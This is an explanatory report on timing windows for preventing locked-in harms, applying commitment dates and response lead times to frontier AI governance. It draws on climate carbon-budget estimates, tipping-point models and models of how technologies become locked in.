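# Timing windows for acting on advanced AI risk before harms become locked in

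## What a window for action is, and when there is none

A window for action is the period when people who could prevent a harm know enough to act and still have time to prevent it. The idea is useful for any danger that builds up before people can see it. Climate scientists use versions of it to ask how long the world has to cut emissions, and scholars of technology policy use it to ask when a government can still change the course of an invention. Researchers and AI companies now use it to ask whether, if advanced AI turns out to threaten national security or humanity as a whole, governments will find out while they can still do something about it.

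A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it by running thousands of specialised chips, which adjust an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few, and the weights of the top open-weight models (those anyone may download) take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government can therefore stop a model much more easily before it is trained than after.

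### The arithmetic

Whether a window exists depends on three quantities. The recognition date is when those able to act have enough evidence, and enough will, to do so. The commitment date is the point after which nobody can prevent the harm, even if it has not yet appeared. The response lead time, written τ, runs from the decision to act until the response works; for a law, that includes drafting it, passing it, staffing an agency and getting companies to comply. Subtracting the lead time from the commitment date gives the latest start date, and the window is what remains after recognition:

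window = latest start date − recognition date = commitment date − τ − recognition date

If the answer is zero or less, there is no window for action. Suppose a response needs four years and decision-makers become convinced at the start of 2027.

| Commitment date | Latest start date | Recognition date | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2026 | 2027 | none |
| 2032 | 2028 | 2027 | one year |
| 2034 | 2030 | 2027 | three years |

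In the 2032 case, the harm is five years away in 2027, but the response takes four years, so only one year remains in which to start it. In the 2030 case, the harm is three years away by the time everyone agrees about it, and it is already too late to prevent.

The window shrinks by a year if persuading people takes a year longer, if the response takes a year longer, or if the commitment date comes a year earlier. People therefore can't settle how long the window is by arguing only about how fast AI is moving. Two people who agree on the commitment date to the month may still disagree about the window, because one thinks a treaty takes two years and the other thinks it takes ten.

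The calculation also uses a fixed lead time, which is optimistic because a technology takes longer to change as more people come to depend on it. Suppose, in the 2032 case, that every year of delay adds six months to the response. A government that starts in January 2028 then needs four and a half years and finishes in the middle of 2032, which is too late. The window shrinks from a year to eight months.

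### An emergency as a formula

Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, set out a related calculation. They were writing about thresholds past which parts of the climate system go on changing by themselves, and they wanted to say what makes a situation an emergency rather than just a serious problem. Their formula is:

E = p × D × τ / T

Here p is the probability of the bad outcome and D is the damage it would do. Their product is risk, as insurers define it. The reaction time to an alert, τ, is the same as the response lead time, and T is the time left to intervene. The fraction τ/T measures urgency. A situation is an emergency only if both risk and urgency are high. A terrible danger that is a century away and takes four years to respond to has an urgency of 0.04, so people can reasonably study it for a while.

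When τ/T is above 1, a response begun today will start to work only after the harm has become unavoidable. In that case, Lenton and colleagues write, "we have lost control". If the commitment date is 2032 and a response takes four years, the ratio rises through delay alone, from 0.8 in 2027 to 1 in 2028 and 1.33 in 2029. Lenton and colleagues thought the climate might already be in this position, because they put the time left to prevent tipping at close to zero and the time to reach net zero emissions at thirty years at best.

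A ratio below 1 means that a response would arrive in time if it started today, but the window can still be empty if nobody will be ready to start soon enough. In the 2030 case, a four-year response with five years left in 2025 gives a ratio of 0.8. The response has to start by 2026, but nobody with the power to act is convinced until 2027, so the window is empty.

Using a single value for T can also hide the risk that there is no window. Suppose the three commitment dates in the table are equally likely. Their average is 2032, which suggests a one-year window, but there is a one-in-three chance that no window ever exists. A single best guess also tends to understate the urgency. The average time left as of 2027 gives an urgency ratio of 0.8, but the average of the ratios for the three dates is about 0.9, because the short deadline raises the ratio more than the long one lowers it. This error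 grows with the uncertainty about T.

The cut-off at 1 is also too sharp, since it assumes a response does nothing until it is complete. Cutting emissions helps long before they reach zero. People may also still be able to limit a harm they can no longer prevent. Lenton and colleagues note that an ice sheet already bound to melt might take ten thousand years at 1.5°C of warming and less than a thousand above 2°C. The formula doesn't reflect this. E keeps rising as T shrinks, so it is highest when prevention is no longer possible. A reader could take that as a reason to spend more and more on a response that can no longer prevent the harm, when the sensible aim is to limit the damage.

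### Collingridge's dilemma

The oldest argument that such windows tend to be empty comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs the argument. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology. Early on, when they can still change it, they don't know enough to justify doing so, and by the time they do, control is "costly and slow". Collingridge's example is the car. In 1908 its design and use would have been easy to change, but no one could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later the problems were obvious, but by then many other things had come to depend on the car as it was.

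In terms of dates, Collingridge claims that recognition usually comes late and that lead times grow while everyone waits for it. Some window can remain, because late control is costly and slow but still possible, and slow control is good enough if the harm is far enough off. The window closes completely only when there is also a commitment date that arrives before slow control can finish.

History mostly supports the weaker reading. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, separates the conditions for knowledge from the conditions for control and argues that experience refutes the extreme form of the dilemma. Industrial democracies put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up. Sometimes people understood the danger early even though the machine was new, because a pollutant behaves the same way whatever emits it. In other cases, such as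 nuclear power and civil aviation, knowledge was poor but control was strong, because a small number of competent operators or a highly standardised design allowed regulators to build in layers of precaution. The article admits that catching up later counts as success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible change along the way, which means that no commitment date falls in the interval.

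That article puts AI on the difficult side, among weakly defined technologies such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology. The term "AI" covers so many activities that people struggle to say what the risk is, and a rule that applies to whatever is called AI will catch harmless activities and miss dangerous ones. This seems right for AI at large but less so for frontier models, because Barnett reports that most AI computing power, measured by performance, is still in relatively few large data centres. At least while that lasts, controlling frontier models looks more like controlling nuclear power than controlling nanotechnology.

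In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) think AI makes the Collingridge dilemma worse because companies keep deploying AI systems in critical infrastructure, where people may notice the consequences only after serious harm. They also point out that Collingridge never considered it insurmountable.

### Keeping the technology correctable

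Collingridge had little faith in better prediction and instead recommended decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. If such a decision is a mistake, people can find out quickly and cheaply, and can undo it quickly and cheaply too. This affects the window for action, because finding the mistake sooner brings the recognition date forward and undoing it faster shortens the lead time. According to Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, this means keeping several technical options alive, moving in small steps, preferring low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost, and choosing systems in which an error makes little difference to the result. They also list what Collingridge thought made a technology inflexible: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure. A society that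 avoids large units to stay flexible gives up economies of scale.

Croy objects that nobody can work out that price in advance. A planner in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution from cars could not have budgeted for monitoring it, so advice to take the most correctable path still requires some of the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. Croy's more modest advice is to keep some correctable options among those under development and to accept that effects can be partly predictable. The electric car was also a new technology in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could forecast the petrol car's in 1908.

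This objection seems correct, and it helps the case for acting on AI more than it hurts it. Foresight can be partial, and Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) build on this in *Artificial Canaries*. They want governments to concentrate on AI applications that are close enough to deployment to influence today but whose effects have not yet appeared, and to look for early warning signs of them. In this report's terms, they aim to make the recognition date earlier.

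Model weights are a harder case for Collingridge. A downloaded model is small, costs almost nothing to copy and needs only a few chips to run. It shows few of his warning signs and resembles the small, cheap units he recommended. That description is accurate for the person running the model, but its small size and easy copying also make it hard for a government to get back. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* makes a broader version of this complaint, arguing that a policy of correcting things later risks acting too late. It also notes that no major jurisdiction had banned research into general AI, either because the threat did not seem immediate or because a ban might push the work elsewhere. So where a step can't be corrected, Collingridge's advice amounts to not taking it until somebody knows more, which makes the decision depend on prediction again.

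### Three things that can close

People who say the window on AI is closing may mean different things. One meaning is the chance to prevent a particular harm, which ends at the latest start date for action. Each harm has its own date, so a government may be too late to prevent one harm but still have time to prevent another.

Another is the ability to restrain the technology. Barnett asks whether major governments could still restrict frontier development if they came to believe that continuing it posed unacceptable risks. A government that has lost this ability may still be able to reduce a harm by other means, such as repairing vulnerable software before an attacker finds it. Keeping the ability does not guarantee success either, because a government can still start too late.

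The third is political willingness. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), written on behalf of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, urges action on legislation. A political opening for new laws can exist whether or not there is still time for them to prevent harm. Willingness is part of the recognition date as defined above, since no response starts until the evidence moves someone to act. Unlike the other two, willingness can come back. A legislature that has lost interest may recover it after an accident, but that does not delay the commitment date.

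Barnett's own classification supports this. He lists fifteen developments that could take away governments' option of restraint and grades each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse. Five are political, and he rates none of those almost impossible to reverse. He rates the influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept international inspection as reversible, and public dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. The five that he rates almost impossible to reverse are all technical. They include the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, and even the development of one, because nobody can yet prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. The grades are one researcher's judgement, and he offers no measurements to support them. Still, the pattern is plausible, because politicians can change their minds but cannot undo the publication of a discovery.

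### Impossible, or merely expensive

The word "irreversible" needs the same care. Some changes are impossible to undo, but many more could be undone through sacrifices that nobody will make, and people easily mistake the second kind for the first. Barnett separates scenarios in which restraint becomes effectively impossible from those in which it remains possible but would require great economic, political or social sacrifices. The spread of AI chips into thousands of small sites might belong in either group, depending on how many sites there are and how intrusive an inspection people would tolerate.

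If reversal is impossible, there is a real commitment date and the calculation holds as written. If reversal is only expensive, the date depends partly on how much people are willing to spend, and it can move later when they become frightened enough. Governments at war, for example, have paid for things they considered unthinkable in peacetime. A forecast that treats every expensive reversal as impossible will therefore put the end of the window too early.

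Whether a harm is irreversible also depends on how long people are prepared to wait for recovery. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review of methods for anticipating sudden ecological change, describes events such as the collapse of fisheries as potentially irreversible "on management-relevant timescales". If a fish stock takes two centuries to recover, nobody who depended on it will benefit. For AI the relevant timescale may be very short. If a dangerous capability does its damage within months, a correction that takes five years will come too late to prevent that harm.

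People can currently only estimate the commitment date for AI, on which the whole calculation depends, and there may be no visible marker when it passes. Barnett writes that his pathways have no clear "points of no return". Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early to keep their options. That follows if acting early is cheap, as he says his own proposals are, but is much less obvious otherwise.

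## How climate science estimates what is committed and what time is left

Climate scientists have spent decades estimating when a given amount of warming becomes unavoidable, which we called the commitment date above. Much of this work concerns 1.5°C of warming above the 1850–1900 average, the more ambitious of the two limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement.

Climate scientists use four methods to estimate what is committed and how much time is left. They calculate how much carbon dioxide people can still emit, simulate what would happen if all emissions stopped, add up what existing power stations and vehicles will emit before they wear out, and look for temperatures at which parts of the climate start to change by themselves. The resulting dates can be decades apart, mostly because "committed" means something different in each method.

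### The carbon budget

The Earth warms roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide (CO2) that people have ever emitted. It makes little difference whether a tonne went up in 1950 or in 2025, so a limit on temperature implies a limit on total emissions. The carbon budget is what remains of that total: the CO2 that people can still emit while warming stays below a stated limit with a stated probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, calculates it like this:

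budget = (limit − warming so far − warming to come from other pollutants − warming after CO2 emissions stop) / k − feedbacks

Here k is the warming caused by each tonne of CO2, and the feedbacks are effects that the other terms leave out, such as thawing permafrost.

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the annual update of this calculation. It puts human-caused warming at an average of 1.24°C over 2016–2025 and future warming from other pollutants at 0.10°C, which leaves 0.16°C before warming reaches 1.5°C. The central estimate assumes no further warming after emissions stop. With k at 0.45°C per 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt, or billion tonnes), 0.16°C corresponds to about 360 Gt. But a ten-year average describes the climate in the middle of the decade, and people emitted another 213 Gt between then and the end of 2025. Subtracting those emissions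 and 7 Gt for feedbacks leaves about 136 Gt using the rounded inputs. The published figure, for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, is 130 Gt from the start of 2026. Rounding can easily explain the difference, since 0.01°C corresponds to 22 Gt.

Forster and colleagues use a rate of 42 Gt a year, at which 130 Gt lasts 3.1 years, until early 2029. Estimates of the rate differ little. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives 42.8 Gt for 2025 and a projected 43.3 Gt for 2026, and the higher figure shortens the time by about a month.

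If emissions instead fall in a straight line to zero, they total half of what constant emissions would over the same period, so the budget lasts twice as long. Emissions would have to fall by almost 7 Gt every year and reach zero in 6.2 years. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reached a similar answer in a September 2026 report. According to Health Policy Watch, UNEP found only one path that stays within the budget, with emissions falling steadily from 2025 to zero by 2031.

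The time left depends much more on the temperature limit chosen, and the odds of staying below it that people will accept, than on the exact rate of emissions. This table gives the budgets that Forster and colleagues calculate from the start of 2026 and the number of years each would last at 42 Gt a year.

| Limit | 83% chance of staying below | 67% chance | 50% chance | 33% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
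| 1.5°C | 30 Gt (0.7 years) | 80 Gt (1.9) | 130 Gt (3.1) | 210 Gt (5.0) |
| 1.7°C | 300 Gt (7.1 years) | 390 Gt (9.3) | 500 Gt (11.9) | 650 Gt (15.5) |
| 2.0°C | 690 Gt (16.4 years) | 860 Gt (20.5) | 1,050 Gt (25.0) | 1,310 Gt (31.2) |

At the start of 2026, less than a year was left for a fairly high chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, and five years were left for a one-in-three chance.

Even these odds understate the uncertainty, because they cover only the uncertainty in k. Forster and colleagues also assume that between 2020 and 2050 methane emissions fall by about half, nitrous oxide by a fifth and sulphur dioxide by four-fifths. The budgets could be about 200 Gt larger or smaller depending on how far people cut pollutants other than CO2, which is more than the whole central budget for 1.5°C. The Global Carbon Project, a research network that makes its own annual estimate, put the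 1.5°C budget at 170 Gt in its 2025 edition, according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). Carbon Brief reports that the 2026 edition put it at 150 Gt.

### Why a year passed and the budget stayed the same

The remaining carbon budget at the start of 2025 was estimated at 130 Gt, and Cosmos reported at the time that it could be gone in little more than three years. People emitted about 42 Gt that year, but the estimate for the start of 2026 was again 130 Gt, which still left about three years.

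Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* explains that estimated human-caused warming rose less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. Warming is running at 0.27°C a decade, so moving the ten-year average forward by a year should have raised it by almost 0.03°C, which would have reduced the remaining budget by about 60 Gt. Instead the average stayed at 1.24°C. According to Forster and colleagues, this was partly because a new version of a temperature dataset slightly lowered the estimates of past warming. The date when the budget runs out therefore moved from early 2028 to early 2029, although emissions had not fallen enough to explain the change.

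Revisions have also lowered estimates of the remaining carbon budget. The IPCC's estimate from the start of 2020 was 500 Gt of CO2, and the figure has since fallen by 370 Gt. Emissions account for about 250 Gt of that drop. Most of the rest came from improved models of aerosols, tiny airborne particles that reflect sunlight and so hide some of the warming from greenhouse gases. As countries clean up their air, more of that warming appears, which shrinks the remaining CO2 budget.

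An estimate of the time left can therefore stay the same for a year or drop by several years at once, even if what people are doing hasn't changed, so it is misleading to read too much into one annual update. The problem is worse for AI. The carbon budget depends on k, a fairly stable ratio between the harm people want to avoid and something they can measure, and nobody has measured an equivalent for AI, such as the danger added by each unit of computation used in training.

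### From a budget to a latest start date

It can be too late to stay within a carbon budget even while some of it remains, because emissions can't stop overnight. Eos reported that in September 2026 UNEP for the first time called staying below 1.5°C impossible rather than unlikely, even though the central estimate of the budget was still above zero.

If CO2 emissions fall in a straight line to net zero, when people remove as much CO2 as they emit, the total is half what constant emissions would produce over the same period. To stay within a budget, the decline must therefore start when the time left at constant emissions is half the length of the decline. If the decline takes thirty years, the minimum Lenton and colleagues give, it has to start fifteen years before constant emissions would use up the budget.

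| Limit (50% chance) | Budget runs out at 42 Gt a year | Latest start for a thirty-year decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | early 2029 | early 2014 |
| 1.7°C | late 2037 | late 2022 |
| 2.0°C | early 2051 | early 2036 |

These dates are rough because they assume constant annual emissions before the decline, but total emissions grew by an average of only 0.3% a year over 2016–2025, according to Carbon Brief. By this estimate, the window for 1.5°C closed more than a decade ago, even though the budget will last until 2029. The window for 2°C is still open, with about ten years left to begin the decline for a 50% chance of staying below that limit. A 67% chance would require starting by the middle of 2031.

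The table also shows that shortening the decline by ten years moves each latest start date five years later. At least on paper, that would bring 1.7°C back within reach, with a start by late 2027.

Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the path with the smallest overshoot (temporary rise above 1.5°C) requires cuts in greenhouse gas emissions of 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Governments' current pledges would produce cuts of only 5–8% and 11–15% by those dates, even if countries carried them out in full.

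### What happens if emissions stop

The zero emissions commitment is the warming that would follow if everyone stopped emitting CO2 tomorrow. Older estimates of "warming in the pipeline" found a lot of further warming, because the oceans are still catching up with the heat that greenhouse gases already trap. But those estimates held the amount of CO2 in the air constant, which would require people to go on emitting, so they don't show that the zero emissions commitment is large.

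After emissions stop, the oceans take up less heat as they warm, which warms the surface further. Oceans and plants also keep absorbing CO2, so the air traps less heat, which cools the surface. The zero emissions commitment is the net change in surface temperature from these two effects.

The main evidence on how much temperatures change after emissions stop comes from ZECMIP, a project in which research groups ran the same experiment on eighteen climate models. MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Is there warming in the pipeline?*. In each simulation, emissions stopped after reaching a total of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon (about 3,700 Gt of CO2, more than people have emitted so far). Fifty years later, the simulated global temperature was on average 0.07°C lower than when emissions stopped, with individual models ranging from 0.36°C lower to 0.29°C higher.

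The average supports the zero in the budget formula, but the spread includes a commitment of 0.29°C, nearly twice the 0.16°C that the central calculation leaves for future CO2. The effect might be smaller in the current climate than in the ZECMIP experiment, since people have emitted less CO2 than the experiment assumes, but the uncertainty is still large compared with the budget. Forster and colleagues find that once they allow for it, along with uncertainty about other pollutants and poorly represented feedbacks, the budgets for a high chance of staying within low temperature limits become negative. A negative budget means the world will pass the limit even if CO2 emissions stop at once.

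The ZECMIP simulations stopped only CO2 emissions. Closing every coal plant and stopping every ship would also end most aerosol pollution, and aerosols fall out of the air within weeks. Forster and colleagues estimate that greenhouse gases alone had caused 1.63°C of warming by 2025, but that other human influences, mainly aerosols, offset 0.26°C of it, leaving 1.37°C. If the aerosols disappeared first, some of the warming they had offset would appear quickly, and then the climate would slowly cool as methane broke down and CO2 levels fell.

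In *Estimating the timing of geophysical commitment to 1.5 and 2.0 °C of global warming*, Dvorak, Armour and colleagues (2022) used a simple climate model to simulate ending all human emissions in each year from 2021 to 2080, and recorded how warm the world became each time. On a middle path for emissions, there was already a 42% chance in 2021 that warming would peak above 1.5°C even if all human emissions stopped immediately, and they expected that chance to reach 66% by 2029. For 2°C, the chance was 2% in 2021 and would reach 66% in 2057.

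They also estimated when the world would be committed to being above 1.5°C in 2100, rather than only passing it temporarily. The probability of that commitment doesn't reach 66% until 2055, because the climate cools after the peak. The 66% commitment date for 1.5°C is therefore 2029 or 2055, depending on whether the harm is a temporary breach or a lasting one.

The year when temperature crosses the limit is different from both of these dates. From the current level and rate of warming, Forster and colleagues expect human-caused warming to reach 1.5°C around 2030. The World Meteorological Organization, quoted by Climate Centre, gives a 75% chance that average temperature over 2026–2030 will exceed 1.5°C. A single hot year isn't enough to show that the limit has been crossed. IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), a summary for policymakers of the work by Forster and colleagues,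 reports that 2024 reached 1.52°C, partly because of a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, and that 2025 fell back to 1.39°C. The IPCC's definition of a crossing depends partly on later temperatures, so official confirmation comes after the crossing itself, and a government that waited for it would be acting well after the commitment date.

Some harms would continue even after temperatures stabilized. The IGCC summary notes that ocean warming has already committed the planet to centuries of sea-level rise. For people on low coasts, the date when warming stops may matter less than how much heat the oceans have absorbed by then.

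### Emissions from equipment that already exists

Scientists can model an immediate end to all emissions, but in practice the owner of a five-year-old coal plant expects to run it for decades. Committed emissions are the future emissions expected from existing equipment if it runs for its normal life, and they depend more on economics than on physics.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, compiled data on the power stations, factories, vehicles, buildings and other fossil-fuel equipment operating in 2018. They used the age, emissions while running and normal lifetime of each type (around forty years for a power station) to estimate how much CO2 the equipment would emit before it wore out. If people kept using it as they had in the past, the total would be about 658 Gt. More than half would come from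 electricity. China accounted for 41% of the total, partly because many of its plants were new. Power stations planned or under construction would add another 188 Gt.

The IPCC's 2022 assessment gave almost the same central figure, 660 Gt from 2018 onwards, with a range of 460 to 890 Gt. Even if the equipment that existed in 2018 had produced all of the world's fossil-fuel and industrial emissions since then, at the 2025 rate of 39 Gt a year, it would have emitted only about 310 Gt in eight years. Nearly 350 Gt would remain, more than twice the current budget for 1.5°C. Companies have also built more equipment since 2018.

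Retirement age strongly affects the estimate. Tong and colleagues' total ranges from 226 to 1,479 Gt, depending on how long equipment lasts and how heavily people use it. For example, a country with forty identical power stations, one built in each of the past forty years, has a combined 780 years of operation left if every station closes at forty. Lowering the retirement age to thirty closes the ten oldest immediately and takes ten years from each of the others, which leaves 435 years. At a retirement age of twenty, only 190 years remain, so halving the lifetime removes about three-quarters of the committed emissions.

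Smith, Forster and colleagues (2019) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5 °C warming*. They assumed that, from the end of 2018, all carbon-intensive equipment would be replaced with zero-carbon versions at the end of its design life. Under that assumption, they estimated a 64% chance of keeping peak warming below 1.5°C. The claim in the title was reasonable in 2019, but it depended on nobody building more ordinary coal plants or petrol cars, and people continued to build both.

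These figures are forecasts of what owners will do if their incentives don't change. A government can close a power station early if it compensates the owner or makes the owner bear the loss, but it also has to replace the electricity. Avoiding committed emissions is therefore possible but expensive, and each new plant adds to the cost.

### Tipping points

The carbon budget treats warming as growing smoothly, but parts of the climate may not respond that way. Some, such as ice sheets, have tipping points, the thresholds that worried Lenton and colleagues.

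Researchers estimate these thresholds by studying how ice and forests responded to warm periods in the distant past, by running models in which warming increases until a system collapses, and by looking for signs of instability today. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 200 papers of this kind. Its best estimate of the threshold was 1.5°C for both the Greenland ice sheet (range 0.8 to 3.0°C) and warm-water coral reefs (range 1.0 to 2.0°C). These ranges are too wide for a government to use a temperature forecast to determine the date when a loss becomes committed.

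Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021) show in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* that a system can pass its tipping threshold for a time and recover, provided that the overshoot is short compared with the time the system takes to respond. They tested this with simple models in which warming peaks and then settles at 1.5°C. A slow system, such as the Atlantic current that carries heat north, could survive overshoots that would tip a fast one.

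The standard textbook model of a tipping point shows why:

s × dx/dt = x² + r(t)

Here x is the state of the system, s is its response time, and r is how far conditions have gone past the threshold. While r is negative, the system has a stable resting point and, some distance away, a point of no return. As r rises towards zero, the two points move closer, and at zero they merge and vanish. Once r is positive, x starts to run away, slowly at first. If r becomes negative again soon enough, the point of no return reappears ahead of the system, and the system returns to its resting point.

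For an overshoot that rises to a peak R and falls back along a smooth curve (a parabola), spending a time t above the threshold, the system recovers if:

R × t² < 4s²

This is a form of the rule that Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2019) set out in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*. The largest safe overshoot is inversely proportional to the square of the time spent above the threshold, so an overshoot that lasts twice as long must be a quarter of the size to be safe. A system that responds ten times more slowly can withstand an overshoot of the same size for ten times as long.

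Armstrong McKay and colleagues give the Greenland ice sheet and the reefs the same central threshold, but estimate that the ice sheet would take about 10,000 years to disappear and the reefs about ten. On UNEP's lowest path, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If warming passes 1.5°C around 2030 and returns to it in 2100, the overshoot lasts about seventy years. That is less than 1% of the time Greenland's ice would take to melt but about seven times as long as the reefs would take to die.

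For the reefs, even 1.5°C of warming now looks like too much. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, which Lenton led, lowered the central estimate of the reefs' threshold to 1.2°C, which human-caused warming has already passed. This fits newer ocean data from Forster and colleagues, who count an average of 58 marine heatwave days a year over 2016–2025, compared with 36 over 2007–2016. Bringing temperature back down by 2100 would come decades too late for most reefs, although cooler water might let some regrow.

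The case that Greenland's ice would survive a temporary overshoot has also weakened. *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* (Stokes, Bamber and colleagues, 2025) argues that the safe limit for the ice sheets is probably closer to 1°C. If so, Greenland would still be above its threshold after a return to 1.5°C, and its overshoot wouldn't end in 2100. Because the ice sheet responds slowly, people would have centuries to cool the planet further, but UNEP's path alone wouldn't save the ice.

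The models that Ritchie and colleagues used are also limited because they treat each system separately and assume its threshold is known. Real systems affect one another. Fresh water from Greenland's melting ice, for example, can weaken the Atlantic current. The result is good evidence that crossing a threshold doesn't by itself commit a system to tipping, but it can't establish how long a particular overshoot of the real climate would be safe.

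UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, puts limiting the peak first and shortening the time above 1.5°C second, according to Fortune (2026). The inverse-square rule might suggest the reverse order, because duration counts for more than height. In practice the order may matter little, because a lower peak usually means an earlier return to 1.5°C. Heatwaves and crop losses also get worse with temperature, whether or not a tipping point is crossed.

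### Do deadlines help?

In 2018 the IPCC reported that keeping warming to 1.5°C would require CO2 emissions to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. Campaigners turned this into the slogan that the world had twelve years left. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) argued in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* that the science didn't show a sudden threshold in 2030. They warned that the public might give up as the deadline approached, or stop listening if it passed without an obvious disaster. People could also use a deadline to justify drastic emergency measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, on the grounds that there was no time for anything else.

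UNEP's announcement that the limit was out of reach revived the worry. Climate Analytics, a climate policy institute, responded with *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026). It complained in part that UNEP had said far too little about phasing out fossil fuels. Climate Analytics warned of apathy but did not measure whether the announcement actually made people more apathetic.

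The best reply to Asayama and colleagues is that the arithmetic behind a budget still works after people miss the target. Every five years of emissions at the current rate adds about 200 Gt and raises peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to Mail & Guardian's account of the UNEP report. Andrew Weaver, a climate scientist quoted in Fortune, says the 1.5°C limit is not "some magical climate cliff" and that each tenth of a degree still matters. Joeri Rogelj, who works on the budget estimates, told Cosmos that the window for 1.5°C was closing and that every small increase in warming matters.

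This answers the charge of fatalism, but only for harms that grow gradually. A coastal city that can no longer avoid 1.5°C of warming still has good reason to prefer 1.7°C to 2°C. The owner of a hotel beside a dying reef has much less to gain from that difference, because the reef has already passed its threshold. A deadline is reasonable when the harm has a threshold and whoever announces the deadline also gives the uncertainty, but it is misleading when it is only a round number chosen for a harm that grows gradually.

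The budget can also be used to estimate how much CO2 must be removed to reverse an overshoot. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* estimates that reversing each 0.1°C would require removing and permanently storing the equivalent of about five years of current CO2 emissions. In the 2026 report, UNEP estimates that returning to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 Gt this century, and doubts that removal on that scale is achievable. At 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt, removing that much would lower the temperature by only 0.14°C. The lowest path exceeds the limit by 0.2–0.3°C, so it presumably also relies on falling methane. Forster and colleagues add that removing a tonne of CO2 may not undo all the warming that emitting it caused, particularly after a large overshoot.

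## How technologies became hard to change, and how long warnings took to produce action

A coal plant can keep emitting for decades because its owner has already paid for it, but this persistence ends when the plant wears out. Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes a standard that has outlasted all of its original equipment. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, the width George Stephenson knew from an old horse-drawn coal tramway near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly preferred wider track, but the width persisted because new trains had to fit the existing track and new track had to fit the existing trains.

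Path dependence means that early events narrow the later choices open to a system. It is one reason lead times grow while people wait for a convincing warning.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the standard model of how technologies become locked in. Two new technologies compete to replace an old one. Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses whichever technology benefits them more at that moment and keeps it. The benefit depends on the user's taste and on how many people have already chosen that technology. A widely used technology improves with experience or becomes more useful to each person who has it, which economists call increasing returns.

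Half the users prefer A and half prefer B. Puffert gives payoffs that work out as follows:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| User who prefers A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier user of A | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier user of B |
| User who prefers B | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier user of A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier user of B |

At first everyone follows their own taste, so one technology's lead over the other rises and falls at random. Suppose A happens to reach 50 users while B has 29. The next user who prefers B would get 8 + 5 = 13 from A and 10 + 2.9 = 12.9 from B, so that user chooses A, and so does everyone who comes later. The critical lead is the strength of the preference divided by the gain from each extra user, 2 / 0.1 = 20. At that lead, someone who prefers B gets the same from both, and once A leads by more, every later user chooses A.

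*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats adoption as a random walk that stops when either technology gets far enough ahead. If users who face a tie follow their own taste, each technology starts with an even chance of winning, and one wins after an average of 441 users. But a lead of only seven users raises a technology's chance to two-thirds. Someone who knew every user's tastes and payoffs, but not the order in which users would arrive, still couldn't predict the winner.

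Lock-in here means a state that is costly but not impossible to leave, and the cost grows as the leading technology gains users. When technology A is 21 users ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 would persuade the next user who prefers B to choose it. When A is 100 ahead, the subsidy has to exceed 8. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, warns that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance has little margin for error. A small subsidy won't revive the loser, and a large one may drive out the winner.

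The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, everybody has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to a new user, plus 0.1 for each earlier user of A, while B is worth 4, plus 0.3 for each earlier user of B. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. After 90 people have chosen A, it is worth 19 to the next user, but B would have been worth 31 if those 90 had chosen it instead. Once there are more than 61 users, the group as a whole would have been better off if everyone had chosen B.

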